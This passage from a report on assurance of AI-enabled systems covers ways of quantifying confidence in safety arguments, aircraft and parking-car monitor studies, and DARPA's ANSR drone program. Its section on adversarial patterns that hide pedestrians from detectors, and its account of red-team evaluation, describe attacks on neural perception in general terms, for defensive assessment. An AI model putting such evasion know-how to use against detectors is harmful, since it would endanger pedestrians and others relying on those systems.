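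| Operational | Six months of logs from a runtime monitor | A frequency in past use | Do the logs belong to the current version? |
| Mechanistic | An analysis of what drives the output "pedestrian" | An explanation | Can others reproduce it? |

These results have no common scale, even when they look alike. A test accuracy of 75% means that a model classifies 75% of unaltered images correctly, while a certified accuracy of 75% means that it is guaranteed to classify 75% of images correctly even under the worst attack within a set limit. An average of the two would describe neither situation.

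Combining evidence into one score can also obscure what the score measures. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an organization accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25, but the example doesn't include an explanation of what the score measures. They found similar gaps in the studies they reviewed, which often had vague acceptance criteria and were inconsistent about the quality of evidence. At most 10% of these studies linked their claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment.

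### How much should one test change the estimate?

The Bayesian approach uses probability as the common scale. It weighs each piece of evidence by how much more probable the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose an assessor initially gives a probability of 0.5 that the robot meets its target of missing fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. A robot that meets the target passes a certain test with probability 0.95, and one that doesn't still passes with probability 0.2. If the robot passes, then

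P(target met | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83.

A pass on a second, independent test raises this probability to 0.96. But if the team reruns the same software on the same images, the robot is certain to pass whether or not it meets the target, so the probability stays at 0.83. An assessor who mistakes the repeat for new evidence will wrongly report 0.96. Most real tests fall between these two cases. For example, new images from the same camera on the same campus provide some new evidence, and someone has to judge how much.

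The result also depends on the 0.2 probability that a bad robot passes, which is hard to measure because robots can be bad in unknown ways. If bad robots actually pass half the time, the probability that a robot is good after two independent passes is only 0.78.

When there are more than a few pieces of evidence, assessors can use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and each arrow shows that one statement directly affects another. Each node has a table that gives the probability that its statement is true for every combination of true and false among the nodes that point to it. Software can then calculate how any observation changes the probabilities of the other statements.

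In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) built a small network to model software testing. Its nodes include the specification, the software and the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is right. An error in the specification can cause errors in both the software and the oracle, so that faulty software passes. In their model, faulty software passes 33% of the time, and software that has passed has a 99.5% probability of being correct.

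Most of that last number comes from the assumed values, which imply a 98.5% probability that the software is correct before anyone runs a test. Passing reduces the probability of a fault from about 1.5% to 0.5%, so testing helps, but much less than a reader might think from the last number alone. Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked" their numbers "from the air", and they see the benefit in trying out changes. For example, requiring a specification that is easy to test reduces the share of faulty software that passes from 33% to 13%.

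### Leaving some belief uncommitted

A probability of 0.5 can mean that good evidence on both sides balances out, or that there is no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory separates these cases by letting an assessor leave part of the belief uncommitted. Suppose a test justifies a belief of 0.7 that the robot meets its target and gives no reason to think that it doesn't. The remaining 0.3 stays uncommitted. The claim's plausibility is the belief plus everything uncommitted, which is 1.0.

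Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their values. If a second test also gives 0.7 to "target met", the uncommitted part shrinks to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the belief rises to 0.91. If it instead gives 0.6 to "target not met" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, the conflict between the two sources has a weight of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The rule discards this part and rescales the rest to sum to 1, which gives 0.48 for "met", 0.31 for "not met" and 0.21 uncommitted.

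This represents ignorance better than a single probability does. But the rule also assumes independent sources, so entering the same test twice would again raise the belief from 0.7 to 0.91. Discarding the contradiction is also risky, because an engineer should find out why two tests disagree sharply.

### An aircraft on a runway

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) presents an early estimate of this kind for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centerline and its heading error. A conventional controller then steers. The claim was that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centerline.

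The researchers used a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same nodes at every time step so that the aircraft's position at each step depends on the previous one. The nodes represent the true distance from the centerline, the neural network's two estimates, the camera image, and an alarm for images unlike the training data. They fitted the model to about 37,000 images from a flight simulator. The model predicts the aircraft's position two seconds ahead. The claim no longer holds once the predicted probability of being 2 metres or more from the centerline reaches 30%. They chose that threshold by engineering judgment, because a lower one would stop the aircraft too often.

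They also checked the model against the simulator's true positions, in conditions that neither the model nor the aircraft's neural network had seen. "Violations" are moments when the aircraft really was at least 2 metres off:

| Neural network and test conditions | Violations detected by the neural network | Violations detected by the Bayesian model | Safe moments recognized by the neural network | Safe moments recognized by the Bayesian model |
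|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, clear, 7:30 | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| First, clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| First, overcast, 7:30 | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Second, overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Second, clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

In the overcast midday test, the second neural network missed almost every violation, while the Bayesian model caught almost all of them but also raised false alarms in a fifth of the safe moments. A monitor like this would clearly be worth having. But the Bayesian model contains its own image classifier, made of 280 decision trees, so the table partly compares two learned image models. The researchers also don't report how many violations each test contained, so a score of 100% could be based on very few.

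The check covers only decisions at the 30% threshold, which are easier to get right than the probabilities themselves. Showing that "95% confident" is accurate would require collecting the moments with that estimate and finding that the aircraft was within 2 metres in about 95% of them. Asaadi and colleagues mention adversarial images only as something that future training data might include.

### A car that parks itself

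*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines a Bayesian network with an explicit symbolic model of the hazards. Its case study is a driverless car that must find a parking space without hitting pedestrians. The car relies on a neural object detector, and the researchers wanted a confidence score that changes with the weather and light while the car is moving.

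The analysis begins with a hazard, such as a car failing to detect an object. Its causes are traced in a fault tree, a diagram that joins causes with "and" and "or". The tree ends in conditions that sensors can measure. For example, heavy rain means at least 0.77 centimetres per hour, and the worst category of fog means visibility below 60 metres. The set of conditions in which the car should work is its operational design domain.

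The fault tree then provides the structure of a Bayesian network, with a node for each event and a probability table for each "and" or "or". An "and" multiplies the probabilities of its causes, which is correct only if the causes are independent, and rain and poor light often are not.

Other nodes represent the evidence about the detector. One represents whether the training data cover the relevant scenes. Another represents how much the detector's output varies when parts of its neural network are randomly switched off, a common way to estimate uncertainty. Further nodes represent whether the tests are adequate.

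An ontology links all this information. It is a formal vocabulary that defines which types of things exist and how they can relate. Its 48 axioms connect an operating condition to an event, the event to a hazard, the hazard to a safety goal, and the goal to its evidence and its node in the Bayesian network. If the fog reading changes, for example, software can follow these links to find every claim that depends on it, which is an advantage over a spreadsheet of test results.

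The ontology records that fog affects the detector, but it doesn't contain the probabilities. Experts fill in most of the initial probability tables, and developers can update them from simulations. The measure of training data can easily mislead because it divides the number of relevant scenes in the data by the total number of samples. If half the images in a collection showed the same foggy corner, the collection would score 0.5 despite covering only one scene.

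The researchers refined the limits of the operating domain by learning rules from simulation runs, but two of the rules, as printed, contradict each other. One puts any speed above about 44 km/h outside the domain, while the other puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if the rain isn't too heavy, with the other conditions unchanged. A boundary may be missing from the printed version, but an ontology is supposed to make contradictions like this easier to find.

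Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the system in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a script changed the weather and the Bayesian network recalculated its score. They don't report the number of trials or compare the scores with the detector's actual misses or with collisions. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but not whether driving is any safer at a score of 0.9 than at 0.7. The 2020 aircraft study provides better evidence on that question.

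### Calculations that give absurd answers

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques and criticized them mainly for lack of validation. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. Most of the proposals came with a single example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer. Only two had any empirical support, an experiment with 31 Master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts.

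Graydon and Holloway then slightly changed the published examples. For nine of the 12 techniques, they found a case that gave an implausible result. Two others had no worked example to repeat, and the example for the last one wasn't suitable.

Their best-documented case concerns a Dempster-Shafer method. The argument is that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with each of 21 hazards. The method calculates how far the evidence is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain, and accepts the argument if sufficiency is well above uncertainty:

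| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Good evidence for all hazards, but a bad operating record | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard, 19 of the others counted as one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

The method accepts the first three versions. One hazard without credible evidence barely changes the result, even though that hazard might be the one that kills someone. The method also accepts the second version but rejects the last, although both describe the same system with the same evidence and differ only in how the analyst counted the hazards.

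A Bayesian technique did no better. In its published example, the assessor is 85% confident that the team found all the hazards, and the calculated confidence in safety is 89.5%. When Graydon and Holloway changed the 85% to 99.9%, the result rose only to 90.0%, and when they changed it to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.4%. An assessor who was almost certain that the team had missed some hazards would therefore still be 86% confident that the system was safe. Another technique considered the frequency and severity of failures separately, so it couldn't distinguish a system whose catastrophic failures are very rare from one whose catastrophic failures are common.

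Graydon and Holloway accept that these cases may be unusual and that the techniques may work well on average, but point out that only experiments or historical studies could show this. They propose testing whether different assessors get similar results when they apply a technique to the same argument, and whether different but equally acceptable arguments for the same system also give similar results. Most importantly, they would test whether systems with high confidence scores have fewer accidents. They claim only that nobody has shown these uses of probability theory to be trustworthy enough for deciding whether to put a system into service, not that the theory itself is at fault.

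### Does the reply work?

Bloomfield and Rushby respond that the critique's counterexamples do not apply to their own method. They also defend the general use of numbers by pointing to the ambiguity of words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, with serious consequences. They concede that numbers can also do harm, and cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers trusted quantitative estimates over the engineers' worries about cold seals.

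Their method calculates a number only after establishing a logically sound argument in which every defeater has an answer or poses negligible risk. This order probably explains much of their confidence, because an argument with worthless evidence for one hazard should fail before the calculation.

They also abandoned their earlier formulas, which multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims or added up the doubts. Both gave very low values for any large argument. With 100 independent claims at 99% each, for example, multiplication leaves only 37%. The new method chooses a formula according to how the supporting claims relate to each other. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with three claims whose confidence is 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

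| How the three claims support the main one | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and nothing is known about how they depend on each other | 0.55 |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 0.61 |
| Each covers an equal and separate share of the risks | 0.85 |
| The weaker claims only repeat what the strongest one covers | 0.90 |
| Each gives independent grounds for the whole main claim | 0.997 |

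(For the third row, each value is the confidence within that claim's own share.)

With the same three inputs, the remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, so the assessor's view of how the evidence fits together can matter far more than the evidence scores. Making that view explicit is a clear improvement because a reviewer can now dispute it.

The formula for separate shares also deals with the counting problem, as long as the assessor adds together the weights of any hazards that are merged. If 20 of 21 equally important hazards have 90% confidence and the last has 5%, the weighted average is 86%. Merging 19 of those 20 and adding their weights leaves the average at 86%, whereas weighting the three remaining hazards equally would lower it to 62%. But the formula alone doesn't fix the masking problem, because 86% still looks respectable for a system with an uncontrolled hazard. Protection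 against masking depends on the earlier logical review and the people who carry it out.

In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, combining two sources of evidence oddly gives less confidence than one of them alone. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. The assessor is only 90% sure that they are independent enough, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 0.9 and get just under 90%. If independence is the only doubt, the worst case is that the analysis adds nothing to the 95% from testing. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%.

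The reply lacks the kind of evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Avoiding known counterexamples is necessary, but it doesn't show that assessors will agree with each other or that the scores predict accidents. In a revised version from March 2026, Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the calculation only as an additional tool, mainly for weighing cost against confidence and for finding weak parts of an argument. That modest use seems reasonable, since a rough ranking is enough to choose which test to pay for next. A regulator deciding whether to approve a car would need the number itself to be right.

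### Attackers don't sample at random

All these estimates become much less reliable when someone is trying to make the system fail. An attacker looks for the system's weaknesses, but frequencies from ordinary use are based on inputs that weren't chosen to exploit them.

The delivery robot missed 0.6 pedestrians in 1,000 on the test images, which meets its target. Suppose that someone designs a printed pattern that hides its wearer from the detector 90% of the time, and that one pedestrian in 1,000 wears it. The overall miss rate is then

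0.999 × 0.0006 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0015,

or 1.5 in 1,000, and the robot fails its target. More tests on ordinary images would only make the 0.0006 more precise. In Bayesian terms, a robot that can withstand such patterns and one that can't are about equally likely to pass an ordinary test, so a pass hardly changes the probability that the robot is secure.

The other two numbers are difficult to estimate. The 90% has to be measured with attacks designed against this detector, and a better attack may appear later. The share of pedestrians who wear the pattern depends on other people's plans, so it isn't a stable frequency and is hard to predict from past logs. It could be zero for years and then jump when somebody publishes the design, and it may rise because the pattern works.

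An attack can also leave the confidence score unchanged. In the parking demonstration, the Bayesian network received the weather, the type of road and the car's speed. An adversarial pattern on a pedestrian's jacket changes none of these, so on a clear day that part of the score would stay high even if the detector missed the pedestrian. The measure of the detector's uncertainty might rise, but an attacker who knows about it can look for a pattern that hides the pedestrian while keeping that measure low.

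*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how organizations can overlook the risk of adversarial attacks. The framework comes from the US Department of Defense, where separate teams review safety and cybersecurity. The security team may look for familiar software vulnerabilities but not test the system with altered sensor data. The safety board may confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without considering that altered data could make it move dangerously. Both teams can then approve a system that an adversarial patch would defeat. Kapusta and colleagues want developers to include adversarial threats in the risk assessment as an external cause, and to test for them with simulated attacks.

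That puts the attacker on the list of hazards but doesn't supply a probability. A robustness certificate can help by bounding the errors an attacker can cause. For example, an attacker limited to perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 0.50 could cause errors on at most 24.5% of the test images for the road sign pipeline of Yang and colleagues, because the rest have certificates. An assessor can report this bound, along with the perturbation limit it assumes, next to the miss rate for ordinary use. Merging the bound and the miss rate into one figure would require the probability that someone attacks and the probability that the attacker stays within the limit, and testing the system can't provide either.

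## What has DARPA's neuro-symbolic assurance program shown?

DARPA planned to test both claims on the same system. In its ANSR program, some teams would build the software for a drone, others would state where that software was safe, and an independent evaluator would try to prove them wrong.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), describes a mission in which a drone flies over a crowded city and a soldier tells it only which area to watch. The drone has to find its own route and build a "common operating picture", an up-to-date map of friendly, hostile and neutral people and vehicles. When DARPA wrote the call, soldiers steered such drones remotely and interpreted the video themselves. The new drone would also carry an "effects payload", which in military usage can include weapons, and a person would supervise its use.

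### How the test works

The assurance teams have to find the drone's "assured region", the conditions in which it provably meets its specification, and estimate the risk everywhere else. A team might prove that the drone stays five metres away from buildings in winds of up to 30 km/h, and estimate how often it would hit one in stronger winds. The evaluator acts as a red team, playing the attacker, and looks for failures where the assurance team has ruled them out.

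Few of the methods for combining evidence have been tested this directly. One collision inside the assured region would show that the proof rested on a false assumption. Risk estimates are harder to check, because measuring how often rare collisions happen takes thousands of flights, which is practical mainly in simulation.

The call sets two numerical targets. One is "an order of magnitude improvement over current baselines", which may mean a tenth of the errors. DARPA expected existing methods to recognize 60% of objects in video when training data were limited, so on that reading accuracy would have to rise to 96%. The target can't mean ten times the accuracy, because that would exceed 100%.

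The other target is a performance loss below 5% when the evaluator changes the scenario, for instance by altering how vehicles move or which kinds are present. DARPA calls these changes semantic variations. Most robustness experiments change pixels instead, so a drone could meet the target and still misread a car with an adversarial pattern on its roof. The evaluator must also develop ways to fool the neural components, but the 5% limit in DARPA's call applies to semantic variations. The limit is still demanding. In the Scallop experiments, the neuro-symbolic models lost less than 5% of their accuracy under attack on only one of the eight tasks, adding two digits.

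DARPA cited two earlier results as grounds for confidence. In one, a system learned a control policy as a short program that developers could verify, and it didn't crash in a new environment. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a neural network's estimates of objects' positions and orientations, raising accuracy to 30–40% above the baseline in several cases. Both results support the idea that symbolic knowledge helps in unfamiliar conditions. As the call describes them, neither involved an attacker.

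### Teams and phases

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (September 2023) named eight organizations that would develop algorithms: UCLA, the University of Central Florida, SRI International, Monash University, Carnegie Mellon University, Vanderbilt University, UC Berkeley, and Collins Aerospace. SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley, and Collins would also develop the assurance framework. Systems & Technology Research (STR), a defense research company, would supply the test missions, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory would evaluate all the work.

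All four organizations responsible for assurance therefore also build algorithms. This helps because they know the systems they have to analyze, but they may end up vouching for their own work. This risk makes the Johns Hopkins evaluation especially important.

The call divides the program into three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months. In the first, the teams test separate parts of the mission in simulation. For example, the flight software receives perfect information about the surroundings, while the perception software receives a safe route to follow. The second phase combines the parts, and the third ends with live exercises at military sites, followed by feedback from soldiers.

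The first phase could provide little evidence about the robustness claim because the flight software received perfect information, so an attack through the camera could not reach it. A forged car or a hidden obstacle could affect the drone's route only from the second phase onward.

### A simulated neighborhood

*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes HAMERITT, the test environment that STR built with Microsoft. HAMERITT simulates a small drone with cameras, a depth sensor and position data. Each mission also includes symbolic information, such as the areas to search, the probability that the target is in each one, and "keep-out zones" that the drone must not enter, some of which apply only during certain minutes.

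This information can be essential. If a mission asks for one blue Chevrolet Impala and the neighborhood has several, no image classifier can identify the target from the car alone. The briefing may include the detail that the target has a white garage to its right. Providing a briefing is reasonable because real missions have them too, but it favors systems that can use symbols. A neuro-symbolic system that beats a purely neural one here may have won because it could read the briefing rather than because it was harder to fool.

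Software that relies on such descriptions also depends on how their terms are defined. Keno and colleagues measure directions counterclockwise from the way the car is facing, so a garage at 270 degrees is on its right. But they define "in front of" as 180 degrees, which is behind the car. This may be only a slip in the paper, but if the software used that definition, a drone would look on the wrong side of the car even if its reasoning were perfect.

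For the program's first evaluation, HAMERITT generated more than 9,000 scenario variations. They differ in the drone's position, height and route, and in snow, rain, dust, fog, wind, foliage and camera noise. Light snow, for example, can hide a car's color. These are ordinary disturbances, not chosen to exploit a particular algorithm's weaknesses. Keno and colleagues leave adversarial tests to the government's evaluation team. Their paper describes the environment and reports no results for any algorithm, including on robustness or mission success.

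### NEUSIS

The program's most detailed published measurements are of NEUSIS, a three-part system from Monash University. Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024) tested it on HAMERITT missions in which a drone has five minutes to find particular cars, such as "a red SUV", in a neighborhood 500 metres across.

The perception part, GRiD, uses a language model to write a short program that calls several ready-made vision networks. One finds the cars, another outlines them, and a third identifies their color and type. GRiD then uses the depth sensor to work out where each car is.

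These detections go to the world model, which has an exact map of the neighborhood's walls, trees and roads. It discards impossible detections, such as a car inside a wall or high above the ground, and combines repeated sightings of the same car. The model reports a car when its probability of matching the description passes a threshold.

The planner, SNaC, uses a constraint solver to decide which areas to search and for how long, based on the probabilities in the briefing. A standard path-finding algorithm then plots a route around obstacles and keep-out zones.

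The baseline combined YOLO-World, a neural network that finds objects from a verbal description, with Fields2Cover, a planner that sweeps an area back and forth. In the table, a car counts as found if the drone reports it within 5 metres of its true position. The F1 score, which also counts false reports, is for the reports at the end of the mission:

| Planner | Perception | World model | Cars found | F1 score |
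|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields2Cover | YOLO-World | No | 29.6% | 4.4 |
| SNaC | YOLO-World | No | 31.7% | 6.2 |
| Fields2Cover | GRiD | No | 36.2% | 24.4 |
| Fields2Cover | GRiD | Yes | 36.3% | 30.6 |
| SNaC | GRiD | No | 40.3% | 41.3 |
| SNaC | GRiD | Yes | 61.8% | 52.1 |

The full system found about twice as many cars as the baseline, YOLO-World. The share of cars found overstates the baseline's performance, because YOLO-World made many false reports and only one report had to be close to the target for it to count as found.

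The contribution of symbolic reasoning to the gain is harder to determine, because Fields2Cover is itself a symbolic planner and the experiment therefore compares two combinations of neural and symbolic parts. Cai and colleagues also added GRiD's improvements one at a time to help separate their effects. The first version had an F1 score of 5.4. Calculating a car's position from its whole outline instead of the center of a box raised the score to 25.3, newer vision networks raised it to 30.7, and training on the colors and types of car raised it to 41.3. The world model added 8 points, and a tracker that follows cars between frames added nearly 3. The largest gain came from better geometry, which a system without logical rules could use just as well.

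The world model had a larger effect on the share of cars found, which rose from 40.3% to 61.8% in the last two rows of the table. The version without the world model has the same F1 scores as one that also lacked the tracker, so the increase probably comes from both components. Still, a reduced world model that applied its knowledge of the neighborhood but did not combine sightings over time found 59.8% of the cars. This is fairly good evidence that simple rules about where a car can be help against ordinary perception errors.

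Those rules would be much less useful against an attacker. A gray sedan that the network misreads as red is still on a road, so it breaks no rule about walls or heights. The map is also trusted context, like the second digit in the backdoor experiments. NEUSIS receives an error-free map and accurate position data, and Cai and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation. An attacker who could shift the drone's position data might make the world model discard real cars because they appeared to be inside walls.

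The experiments measured mission success under somewhat difficult conditions but did not test such attacks. Their "adversarial conditions" are look-alike cars, for example one with the right color and type but outside the search area. The simulator can also add night, snow and fog, but the paper averages the results over all missions, so readers can't calculate how much performance falls in bad weather. The paper also doesn't report collisions or entries into keep-out zones.

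NEUSIS also combines neural and symbolic parts more loosely than DARPA had in mind. In its call, DARPA asked for "deep" integration and sketched, but did not require, a training procedure that alternates between adjusting a network's weights and searching for a symbolic program that reproduces the same data. NEUSIS mostly connects finished networks to a map and a solver, so its results provide little evidence about whether deeper integration works.

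### The assurance framework

Public descriptions of the assurance work are much less detailed. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* puts SRI's funding at $5.4 million and says that it is developing TrinityNS, a framework that combines large pretrained networks, logic programming and generative AI for several types of data. The one-sentence description contains no measurements of robustness, mission success or risk.

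SAM Daily's *Assured Neuro-Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)* (2023) records a $5,672,990 contract from June 2023 for a Vanderbilt project whose name and date suggest that it is the university's part of ANSR. According to Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, people expect neuro-symbolic AI to bring advantages in engineering effort, verification, performance and safety, but these claims "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". This is a reason for doing the project, not a result of it.

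DARPA gave Berkeley and Collins Aerospace the same assurance task but did not describe their methods in its announcement. Keno and colleagues planned to use Scenic, a Berkeley language for describing simulated scenes, to generate more varied missions. This would give the assurance teams more conditions to test but wouldn't by itself produce an estimate of risk.

### Results against the targets

NEUSIS made a large improvement in finding parked cars, but this doesn't establish that the program met its target of a tenfold improvement. The share of cars found was 2.1 times the baseline's. The F1 score for the final reports was almost 12 times as high, largely because the baseline's score was close to zero. Finding parked cars is also only a small part of building a common operating picture, and DARPA's own reference point for the complete mission was a remotely piloted drone with the best existing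 machine learning.

The papers on HAMERITT and NEUSIS contain no figure to compare with the 5% limit. Testing the limit would require measuring the same system's performance on its training scenarios and on the evaluator's altered ones.

Neither paper compares an estimate of risk with what happened afterwards. The closest estimate to one of risk is the world model's probability that a car matches the description. About 60% of NEUSIS's final reports were correct, and one could check whether the probabilities behind them were also around 60%. Cai and colleagues don't make that comparison, and it would only test estimates of mistaken identity, whereas DARPA asks in its call for the risk to the mission.

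The most important missing evidence is the Johns Hopkins evaluation, which was supposed to bring the red team and the assurance claims together. DARPA's program page does not give its findings, but that doesn't mean the evaluation failed or never took place. The call requires a final report to DARPA after each phase, and a defense agency has obvious security reasons not to publish its drones' vulnerabilities.

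### Where the program stands in 2026

Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* gives the program's budget from the Defense Department's estimates of June 2025:

| Fiscal year | Budget |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $9.62 million |
| 2024 | $14 million |
| 2025 | $19 million |
| 2026 | $4 million |

The total is about $47 million. Vincent Carchidi, the analyst who wrote the article, attributes the drop in 2026 to a reorganization of DARPA's budget and probably to the program being almost complete. The 2026 figure was a plan, so actual spending may have differed.

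The original timetable suggests a slightly later end. DARPA told applicants to assume a January 2023 start, so the 48-month program would end in January 2027. If work began with Vanderbilt's contract in June 2023, it would end in mid-2027. Either way, the live phase should be under way in October 2026. But $4 million is less than half of the first year's budget, which seems little for live exercises unless money from earlier years also pays for them. The program may equally have become shorter or smaller.

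In February 2026, DARPA's program page still described the aims of ANSR but gave no current phase, end date or results, so it is unclear whether a drone has flown the live mission.

By then DARPA was already presenting another program, CLARA, which also combines machine learning with automated reasoning. DARPA (2026) lists weak assurance among the disadvantages of machine learning and argues that adding specialized reasoning components to systems built around learning is not enough. The criticism is aimed at industry rather than ANSR, but it suggests that DARPA considers the problem unsolved and still expects logic to be part of the solution.
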